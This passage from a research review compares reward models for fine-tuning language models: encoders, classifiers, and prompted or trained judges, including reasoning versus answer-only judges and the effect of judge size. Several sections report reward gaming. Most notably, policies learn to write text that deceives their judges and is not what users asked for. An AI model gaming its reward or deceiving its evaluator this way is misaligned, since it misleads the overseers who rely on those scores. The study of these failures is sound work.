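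Raw similarity between any two explanations tends to be high, so the researchers subtracted the similarity to an average explanation from the dataset and multiplied the result by four. The rewards then covered most of the range from 0 to 1. In other runs, they replaced the encoder with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the tutor's text, or with a prompted judge. Every version also rewarded a correct final answer, the required format, and a non-empty reasoning section.

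Three language models compared the resulting explanations, and the researchers converted the outcomes to Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Encoder similarity | 1554 |
| Encoder similarity and word overlap | 1542 |
| Word overlap | 1507 |
| Textbooks and example answers, no GRPO | 1485 |
| Prompted judge | 1481 |
| Starting model | 1467 |

A gap of 74 points means that the encoder-trained policy should win about 60% of comparisons with the judge-trained one. The judge-trained policy did no better than a model with no reinforcement learning. The choice of reward affected only the explanations. Accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions was nearly identical under all three main rewards, at about 58%, presumably because each run included the same reward for correct answers.

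This is good evidence that a small reward model that takes little compute can work, but weak evidence that encoders are better than judges. The encoder compares each answer with a tutor's explanation, which requires far less understanding than judging whether an explanation is sound without a reference. The paper doesn't name the judge or explain how its verdicts became rewards, and a weak judge, or one that gave most answers similar grades, would explain the result equally well. Because the researchers added the rewards together, a component with a narrow range would have had little influence on training.

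They call the judge-trained version less stable because its ratings varied more between runs. Their description suggests that they repeated the evaluation three times, not the training, so the wider spread doesn't show that training with a judge is less stable.

### A trained classifier and a prompted judge for greetings

A month earlier, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite result in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions, such as buying a new car. This task has no single correct answer for an encoder to compare against.

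One reward came from a Bradley-Terry classifier trained on 7,896 preference pairs. To produce these pairs, the researchers had several language model agents argue for and against each greeting before another agent gave a verdict. The other reward came from a prompted judge that marked each greeting 1 for good or 0 for bad. They refined the judge's prompt by having another model write bad greetings that were increasingly hard to detect, and by correcting the judge on labelled examples.

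Human evaluators scored the results for language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. The last column below shows their combined score on a scale from 1 to 3, using the weights in the study's rubric.

| Training | Good festival greetings | Other good greetings | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% | 2.00 |
| Example greetings | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.36 |
| Judge | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.57 |
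| Examples, then classifier | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
| Examples, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.38 |

Training with the classifier alone did not converge, so the table omits it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better reward. The judge produced the best policy and needed no example greetings. When training with each reward started from the same policy, though, the classifier did slightly better on every measure in the table. The table's percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per test and a standard error of about one point, so this difference is too small to show which reward is better.

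The judge may have done worse after the example greetings because it more often gave every greeting in a group the same reward. It approved 56% of the untrained policy's festival greetings and 93% of those the policy wrote after learning from examples. If every prompt had the same approval rate, about 1% of groups of eight would get identical rewards before the examples and 54% after. A classifier's graded scores can still separate eight good greetings. It is less clear why the classifier failed without the examples, but the untrained policy's greetings may have been too unlike those the classifier had learned to score.

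The judge was also lenient. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad greetings, it accepted 97.7% of the good ones, but about a fifth of the greetings it accepted were bad. The debating agents were slightly more accurate overall, at 87.6% to the judge's 85.5%, but again the more accurate source of labels didn't lead to the best policy.

### Correct labels and learned rewards

In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared a learned reward with a check against the right answer. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The check gave 1 for the correct label, 0 for the wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. Accuracy reached 96.4%, compared with 75.7% for the same model with only a prompt.

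The researchers also wanted the model to justify its label, so they trained a BERT classifier to reward both correct labels and good justifications. GPT-4o ranked four responses to each of 5,000 sentences, always placing a correct label above a wrong one and preferring a label with an analysis to a label alone. With this reward, GPT-4o's average rating of the policy's analyses rose from 3.479 to 4.104 out of 5, but accuracy fell to 89.7%, nearly tripling the error rate.

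Somayajula and colleagues suspect that the small training set and reward gaming caused the lower accuracy. The check also uses the correct label for each sentence, whereas BERT has to predict it. GPT-4o both chose the reward model's training preferences and rated the analyses, which may make the learned reward look better than it is. The experiment included no generative reward model, so the loss of accuracy comes from replacing a reliable check with an estimate, and a generative judge could cause the same loss.

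A more recent method from Pronesti and colleagues combines the two rewards by ranking answers first by whether they are correct and then by a learned score. In their example, a wrong answer has the highest learned score of six answers. GOPO would give it the maximum advantage of 2, but their method gives it −0.4. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess clinical trials for bias. It averaged 57.7% with a correctness reward under GRPO, 54.7% with a learned reward under GOPO, and 59.5% with both rewards under their method.

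### Who judged, how often and what matched

| Study | Who judged the policy | Repeated training runs | Reward model sizes | Information available to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | None reported | Matched | Same labels, but explanations only for the judge |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5 | None reported | Same classifier | Identical |
| Pappone and colleagues | Three language models | Three runs, apparently of the evaluation | Not matched | Tutor's text for the encoder |
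| Wei and colleagues | People, and both labelling systems | None reported | Not matched | Different training data |
| Somayajula and colleagues | Correct labels, and GPT-4o for analyses | None reported | No model in one case | Correct label for the check only |

Only Wei and colleagues had people evaluate the main comparison. In the other experiments, language models did the final evaluation of open-ended text, and they may favour the same outputs as a language model that supplied the reward. This could give an advantage to policies trained with language-model judges, although three such evaluators preferred the policy trained with the encoder to one trained with a judge.

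*EnGRICH* (2026) has a tighter design. Its four training runs use the same prompts, starting policy, settings and number of answers, and differ only in the reward model. The final evaluators are independent of the reward models. However, all the reward models are generative, so the experiment can't compare a judge with a classifier.

The most serious weakness is the lack of repeated training. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) repeated GRPO training of an image generator with different random seeds. When the rewards came from the method in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which ranks answers through rounds of competition, the win rate averaged 60.4% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Other rewards had standard deviations of about four to six points. Language models may vary less, but if they varied as much, a 5.5-point gap between two single runs, like the main gain in *RRC*, would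 often arise by chance.

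## Experiments on the judge's size and on reasoning before the verdict

In accuracy tests, a larger judge usually beats a smaller one, and a judge that reasons before its verdict often beats one that doesn't. Larger judges and reasoning judges both use more compute, and a reasoning judge may write a thousand tokens about every answer the policy produces. Two studies from 2026 tested whether reasoning also makes a judge better at training a policy, and reached opposite conclusions.

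### Answer-only judges trained better storytellers

Raychev and colleagues trained language models to write short stories, using the Qwen3 family for every policy and judge. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference evaluator on 21,000 story pairs from *LitBench*, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 22,000 other pairs and trained judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

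The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Online DPO training lasted about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of stories for the reference evaluator to compare and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. The table shows how far the policy trained with an answer-only judge led the one trained with a reasoning judge, each at its peak.

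| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best samples, which reduces the effect of a single lucky sample, gives the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points. Online DPO uses only the order of the two stories, so the crowded verdict probabilities to which *RRC* attributes reasoning judges' poor results can't explain this reversal.

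The exception is the smallest policy, where the interval includes zero, so neither judge was clearly better. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the lead grew with the size of the policy. Under the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy at around step 320, and the 8B policy at around step 130. Larger policies may learn to exploit a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, in which case the smallest one hadn't yet done so by step 460. For a short training run on a very small model, the choice between the two formats may matter little.

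Policies trained with answer-only judges also held their gains better. They lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the reference evaluator's rating of one 4B policy fell by 301 points, while the rating from the reasoning judge used to train it rose by 163.

### A less accurate checkpoint that trained a better policy

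Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so chance could explain this result, but it fits the larger pattern.

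The DPO loss shows how a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-probability ratios in that loss, with the truly better story first. A correct verdict gives the loss $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and a wrong one gives $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The gradients of the two losses differ by

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

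The harm from a wrong verdict thus depends on $\nabla_\theta\Delta$, which measures how strongly that pair of stories changes the policy's parameters. Static accuracy counts every mistake equally, so two judges with the same accuracy can still push the policy in different directions.

The trainer may also filter out different pairs under different judges, and the accuracy test uses stories that people wrote rather than the policy's own. Raychev and colleagues offer these only as possible explanations because they did not keep the data needed to test them.

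### How much weight the reversal can bear

The judges differed in training method as well as format, since the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation. Training the reasoning judges by imitation would have made them worse, at least in static accuracy. A 4B judge that imitated the reasoning of the 32B Qwen3 model reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for the 4B judge trained by reinforcement learning.

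A more serious problem is that the reference evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. On unfamiliar text, a fine-tuned judge might fall back on the preferences of the model it was built from. If the answer-only judges and the evaluator do this in similar ways, some of the measured advantage comes only from the judges' resemblance to the evaluator. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

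A second evaluator, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared 80 pairs of stories from 4B policies at their peaks. It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges). These comparisons are too few to overturn the main result, but they don't support it either.

The ratings are also noisy. In a related experiment, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps, so leads of 35 or 41 points mean very little. The intervals in the table account for the limited number of comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

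A high rating did not guarantee varied writing. When the policy and judge both had four billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably object, but an evaluator that compares two stories at a time cannot detect the repetition.

All the judges in the study give their verdicts as text. Because the study includes no classifier, it can't show whether one trained on the same labels would have produced better policies.

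### A reference evaluator that reasons

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design but a different kind of reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b. This open OpenAI model reasoned at length, then scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, covering many kinds of user request. The answer-only judges learned to write just the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the evaluator's reasoning and scores, then had a round of reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed badly formatted output.

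Liu and colleagues trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which produces finer distinctions than whole numbers.

The table shows how well several judges agreed with the reference evaluator on fixed answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and the results of training a policy with each judge.

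| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement | Evaluator's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | Scores | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, answer-only, with written criteria | Scores and the evaluator's criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores, by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores, by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low |
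| 4B, reasoning | The evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning | The evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Became very high |

Agreement did not reliably predict these outcomes. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the evaluator's reasoning led to high scores. An answer-only judge had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies ended in severe reward gaming. The researchers tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14B answer-only judge, and none prevented this.

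Liu and colleagues also trained three versions of the 8B judge on short, medium and long reasoning, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. As reasoning length increased, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the evaluator's scores for the resulting policies rose as well. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' scores peaked higher than with the answer-only judge of the same size, but they still fell afterwards.

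Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had got their high scores by writing text that deceives language-model judges instead of doing what the user asked. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, one of these Llama policies also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, so an evaluator from outside the experiment didn't expose the problem either. The study therefore isn't evidence that reasoning judges produce better policies, but it does show that a judge trained on an evaluator's reasoning can lead a policy to produce whatever that evaluator rewards, even when the evaluator is wrong.

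### Why the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues found that models trained with such judges did poorly. The reasoning judges that did well in the earlier study had been trained on the evaluator's reasoning. That was impossible in the story experiment because its evaluator produces no written reasoning.

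The answer-only results are harder to reconcile. These judges did slightly worse late in training in one study and failed badly in the other. Liu and colleagues trained for more than twice as many steps, and most of their policies eventually received the highest possible score from their answer-only judges. The tasks and algorithms also differed. Online DPO itself restrains drift, although adding a KL penalty didn't help Liu and colleagues.

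In each study, the judges that did best had learned to reproduce their reference evaluator's full output, which was a single letter for the story evaluator and both reasoning and a score for gpt-oss-120b. A possible explanation for both results is that close imitation makes a judge share the evaluator's preferences and blind spots, which raises the scores the evaluator later gives. To test this, researchers would have to train both kinds of judge against both kinds of evaluator and have people make the final comparison.

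### Does a larger judge train a better policy?

The two studies agree more closely about size. With a 4B policy, Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peaks of 1488, 1549 and 1719 points, so there was still a clear gain from using a judge more than three times as large as the policy. Size helped reasoning judges less consistently, and the 8B one led to a slightly higher peak (1507) than the 14B one (1451). In Liu and colleagues' study, larger answer-only judges generally led to higher peaks and later collapses, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the collapse.

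Raychev and colleagues fitted a simple formula with six coefficients to only 16 runs, so its estimates describe their experiment and can't predict the results of others. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. Training the judge mattered at least as much as its size. In a separate set of ratings, a 4B policy peaked at 961 points with a trained 4B answer-only judge and at 476 with the same model given only a prompt.

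Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested size using much smaller policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The policies solved grade-school word problems, and the reward came from a prompted judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured how much more likely the judge became to accept wrong solutions as the policy learned to increase its reward. On this scale, 0 means no change from the start of training and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong solution.

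With the 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters ended at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. Larger judges held up better within that family, but judges of about the same size from different families varied widely. An 8B Llama judge ended at 0.67 and a 7B OLMo judge at 0.85. Across all 12 pairings of judge and policy, the best predictor of where a judge ended was how reliably it had initially scored correct solutions above wrong ones on the policy's own answers (correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Razin and colleagues' advice to measure accuracy on those answers would have helped here.

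Larger judges reduced the policies' accuracy less, but none measurably improved it. None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than four percentage points, about one standard error. The 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the 1.5B judge but stayed at 33% under the 7B judge. Wang's control, which rewarded correct answers directly, raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but had no detectable effect on the 0.5B policy, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smallest model.

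The gains from a bigger judge seem to level off at larger sizes. *RANGER* (2026) trains an agent to find information in a graph, using a language model as the judge that rewards its choices. An agent trained with an 8B judge did worse than the paper's baseline. Using a 24B judge improved the agent substantially, but increasing the judge's size to 128B added little. The 8B judge also gave the most generous rewards, which the paper attributes to that judge's errors.

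Written criteria can reduce the need for a large judge. In *QUBRIC* (2026), where the judge checks each answer against a list of requirements, a 32B judge did about as well as a 235B one. *EvoLM* (2026) trains an 8B policy with criteria that improve during training, and compares judges from 0.6B to 32B. The 1.7B judge led to the best policy, which averaged 69.3%, while the larger judges led to averages between 66.5% and 69.0%. Even the 0.6B judge, which scored below chance on RewardBench 2, led to 67.9%. All the results fall within three points of each other, so they are better evidence that judge size hardly mattered than that 1.7B is the ideal size.

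### Small classifiers that trained better policies than large ones

A reward model can also make up for its size with different training. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built classifiers called POLAR with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Before seeing any human preferences, POLAR learns to recognise whether the same language model wrote two answers to a prompt. If one model wrote $a_1$ and $a_2$ and another wrote $b$, the loss is

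$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with "written by the same model" in place of "preferred by a person". It needs no human labels, so the researchers could generate as much data as they wanted. They then tuned POLAR on human rankings of three answers. The best answer served as a reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best answer as closer to that reference than the worst answer. During PPO, the reward measures how close the policy's answer is to a reference answer for the same prompt.

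The table gives each policy's average over 20 benchmarks, before PPO and after PPO with different reward models. All of them are classifiers.

| Policy | Before | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

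The smallest reward model, the 1.8B version of POLAR, beat one 40 times its size with every policy. But POLAR had a reference answer for every prompt, while its rivals in PPO did not. The Italian exam encoder had a similar advantage from its tutor's explanations. To measure the effect, Dou and colleagues trained versions of the 1.8B model without the new pretraining, both with and without reference answers, and used InternLM3-8B as the policy. An ordinary classifier raised the policy's average from 56.5 to 57.6. Adding reference answers raised it to 59.5, still below the result with the 72B model, and adding the new pretraining raised it to 62.6. So the pretraining contributed more than the references, and the small model needed both to beat the 72B model. Tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left its average at 56.4, so the references alone don't explain the gain.

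Size still mattered within POLAR. The two versions scored about the same on fixed answer pairs, but in PPO the 7B version improved the Llama policy by 3.6 points more than the smaller one did. A developer who compared only their scores on fixed pairs would have seen no reason to choose the larger version.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a small classifier with a larger judge more directly. Their reward models decide whether an answer to a science question meets each item on a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted results make up the reward. They obtained each decision from a Qwen3 model's written verdict, from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or from a linear classifier applied to its internal representation. They trained only the classifier, on labels from GPT-4o.

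| Model | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The scores are macro-F1, which measures agreement with GPT-4o, weights met and unmet criteria equally, and has a maximum of 1. A classifier on the 0.6B model scored much higher than the written verdicts of the 8B model. The small models evidently represent much of the information the task requires but don't express it in their written verdicts.

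Xie and colleagues then trained a policy with GRPO. Its score on the criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7B classifier and to 0.594 with the written verdicts of an 8B judge, which took 10.7 times as long to produce the rewards. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a small classifier beat a larger generative judge. However, the two differed in training as well as output type, because the classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels while the 8B judge was only prompted. Some of the classifier's advantage still seems to come from its output type. When the researchers tuned the 1.7B model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its score rose from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the classifier's 0.835.

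### Small judges with only a prompt

Without training, small language models are poor judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 of them, with 270 million to eight billion parameters, on four domains of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The models averaged 17.3% when they graded each answer separately, 19.7% when they compared pairs, and 21.0% when they ranked all four answers together. They did worse than guessing partly because ties and unreadable verdicts count as errors. With those left out, separate grading scored 26.6%, still close to chance.

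In FLIP, the researchers' alternative, the model reads only the answer and guesses the prompt, instead of judging the answer. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real prompt, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of the guess's words that appear in the prompt with the share of the prompt's words that appear in the guess. Suppose the prompt is "Name three rivers in France" and the model guesses "List longest rivers in France". Three of the five words in each match, so both shares are 0.6, and so is the reward. If the answer had been about German cheese, the guess would share hardly any words with the prompt, and the reward would be close to zero.

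FLIP averaged 34.5% with the same 13 models. Nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from the focus domain (staying on topic), where it scored 59.6%. It scored about 27% on mathematics and 28% on factuality, so it detects few wrong answers that are on topic. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, comparing pairs beat FLIP in both domains. FLIP also can't reward a proper refusal of a dangerous request, and one-word answers give it too little information.

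In GRPO training, the differences were smaller than these accuracy scores suggest. The policy was a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that already reasons before answering, and the researchers tested it on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Its average rose from 62.3 to 63.5 when a 1.7B model graded its answers, and to 64.6 when the same 1.7B model was used for FLIP. With a 4B model, the average was 64.1 for grading and 64.9 for FLIP. A judge that scored 24% in the accuracy test still improved the policy a little.

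An appendix to the paper adds results for small classifiers from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Three ways of using the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model give these RewardBench 2 scores, in percent:

| Use of the model | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to grade each answer | 18.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| FLIP | 65.7 | 28.4 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Trained as a Skywork classifier | 79.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 71.6 |

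The two sources treat badly formatted verdicts slightly differently, but that can't explain gaps this large. Every row has the same number of parameters, so the weakness of small prompted judges doesn't reflect a limit on what a small reward model can learn. Skywork's developers trained their series on 26 million preference pairs, and few teams could collect that many for a new task. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained classifier wherever one suits the task, and FLIP where no preference data exists.

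## Small generators that rewards did or did not steer

A very small reward model can steer a policy well if it has had the right training. It is less clear whether a very small policy can learn from a reward. In experiments, some policies with about a hundred million parameters improved, some hardly changed, and some got worse.

### Why film reviews are an easy task

The familiar success is the film-review exercise, in which a BERT sentiment classifier steers the smallest GPT-2 model towards positive reviews. It works because GPT-2 already writes plenty of positive continuations. The best possible policy under the RLHF objective is a reweighted version of the starting policy:

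$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training therefore moves probability between answers that the policy can already write. Suppose 30% of GPT-2's continuations are positive. About 94% of groups of eight will contain both positive and negative continuations, so nearly every group provides a training signal. Raising the positive share to 95% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.96 from the starting policy. If good answers instead started at a probability of one in 10,000, the policy would almost never sample one, and reaching 95% would require a divergence of about 8.6.

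The smallest models struggled even with this task, so "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" used larger ones. The paper also fine-tuned its policy, GPT-2-large, on film reviews before training it with any reward.

For the same drift from the starting policy, DPO reached a higher sentiment score than PPO. This held even when PPO received the classifier's own error-free scores and DPO saw only which of two reviews the classifier preferred.

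### Stories and conversations

In *BabyStories*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried a harder task, story writing. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 million and 774 million parameters from scratch on the 100 million words of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Each model wrote two stories for each of 100 openings, and two student annotators chose the best and worst of the four. Each choice gave five comparisons, so the researchers had 500 pairs to train a classifier built on the larger GPT-2. They then used the classifier to train both models with PPO.

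A graduate student then rated stories for 100 new openings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, before PPO | 7.84 | 6.11 | 3.49 | 1.94 |
| 125M, after PPO | 6.82 | 5.66 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 774M, before PPO | 7.65 | 6.23 | 3.94 | 2.35 |
| 774M, after PPO | 7.62 | 6.21 | 4.48 | 2.87 |

The small policy's grammar and creativity got worse, and its stories became long and repetitive. The larger policy followed the opening more closely and its plots made more sense, though the plot improvement was only weakly significant (p < 0.1). Zhao and colleagues suggest that feedback training may need a minimum number of parameters.

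A size threshold is possible, but the experiment allows other explanations. The reward model started from the larger policy's weights, so it may have represented that policy's stories better. The small policy's repetition could also come from an unstable PPO run or from a classifier that gave long stories higher scores, and the ratings of the finished models can't distinguish these causes. With one rater and one run per size, the evidence for a threshold is weak. The larger policy's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, also rose from 61.7 to 66.8, but two of the eleven tasks account for the whole rise.

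Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, kept the policy fixed and changed the reward. Their policy was a 135-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and the adults around them. They wanted it to reply to a caregiver as a child would, and tried four rewards with PPO. Three of them relied on a teacher, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

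- word overlap with a reply that the teacher wrote
- similarity to that reply according to a small encoder
- the likelihood of the policy's reply according to the teacher, ranked against ten replies of the teacher's own

The fourth was a grade from 0 to 5 by a prompted judge, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

They also ran DPO on two sets of pairs. The preferred reply was a real child's in one set and the teacher's in the other. The rejected reply was always a random utterance by a real child. The test measured how often the model gave a child's real reply a higher probability than an unrelated one of the same length.

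| Training | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0% |
| PPO, encoder similarity | 61.1% |
| PPO, judge's grade | 60.6% |
| PPO, likelihood under the teacher | 63.7% |
| DPO, real replies | 68.4% |
| DPO, teacher's replies | 64.9% |

All four rewards lowered accuracy, and the judge lowered it most. The judge's average grade rose by only about 0.5 and then fell steadily from around step 3,000. It almost never used the ends of its scale, 0 and 5. It was also instructed to give low grades to very short answers, which may have worked against the test because real children often reply in two or three words.

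The encoder result contrasts with the Italian medical exam, where similarity to a tutor's explanation was the best reward. Good explanations of an exam answer resemble each other because the question has one right answer, but a mother's remark has many good replies, so the teacher's reply is an arbitrary target.

The likelihood reward is the most informative failure. It rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, meaning the policy went from beating six of the teacher's ten replies to beating eight. So a 135-million-parameter policy could follow a reward, but this reward measured something different from the test.

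The comparison also favours DPO. Padovani and colleagues built its 18,000 natural training pairs in the same way as the 8,000 test pairs, so DPO training used the same task as the test, while PPO training did not. The test uses only replies that people had said, so it doesn't measure whether PPO improved or damaged the policy's own replies. The researchers call the work a pilot study and did not search extensively for good training settings, which could matter a great deal for PPO.

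### Do moderately accurate classifiers teach better?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported a more surprising failure. Their policies were three T5 models, with roughly 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, which wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The rewards came from classifiers that judged relevance, factuality or completeness and were built on Longformer, an encoder for long texts. The researchers saved each classifier at many points in its training, from nearly untrained to most accurate, and ran PPO with the different versions. They then used three separate classifiers to assess the policies.

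For every quality and every policy size, the best policy came from a moderately accurate classifier. Chen and colleagues conclude that very accurate reward models can cause overfitting. However, none of their classifiers was very accurate:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward classifiers | Accuracy of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

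The assessors were barely better than the best reward classifiers, and a weak assessor hides real differences. Suppose a share $p$ of a policy's sentences is relevant, and the assessor is right with probability $a$ about relevant and irrelevant sentences alike. The share it reports is

$$\hat p = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,p$$

With $a = 0.696$, a true difference of 10 points between two policies would appear as only 3.9 points. This assumes the assessor's mistakes are random. If its mistakes resemble those of some reward classifiers, policies trained with those classifiers will look better than they are.

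Chance could also produce much of the pattern. The published settings list a single random seed, and each classifier has many moderately accurate versions but only one most accurate version. If ten versions were equally good for training and the results differed only by luck, a version other than the most accurate would rank first 90% of the time. The agreement across three policy sizes makes pure luck less likely, but the sizes shared the same reward classifiers and assessors, so they are not independent tests.

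Reward variance, which Razin and colleagues' theorems link to learning speed, is another possible explanation, but it fits only some of the data. For the smallest policy, the best classifier's rewards varied more than those of the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality.

The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a few points of accuracy predict a better policy, but less reason to think that accuracy does harm. All the classifiers were mediocre, so it can't show what a 95% accurate one would have done.

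### Rewards that did steer their policies

PrefBERT, the 150-million-parameter encoder, had more success as a reward. It was trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. Given a reference answer and the answer to score, it learned to predict the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, its developers used it with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct policies with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 open-ended prompts.

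They compared it with GRM, a three-billion-parameter classifier that uses no reference answer, and with two older measures of similarity to the reference. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, and BERTScore compares an encoder's internal representations of the words. The table shows the share of answers rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Reward | 1.5B policy, GPT-4's ratings | 3B policy, GPT-4's ratings | 3B policy, people's ratings | Words per answer, 3B |
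|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRM | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |

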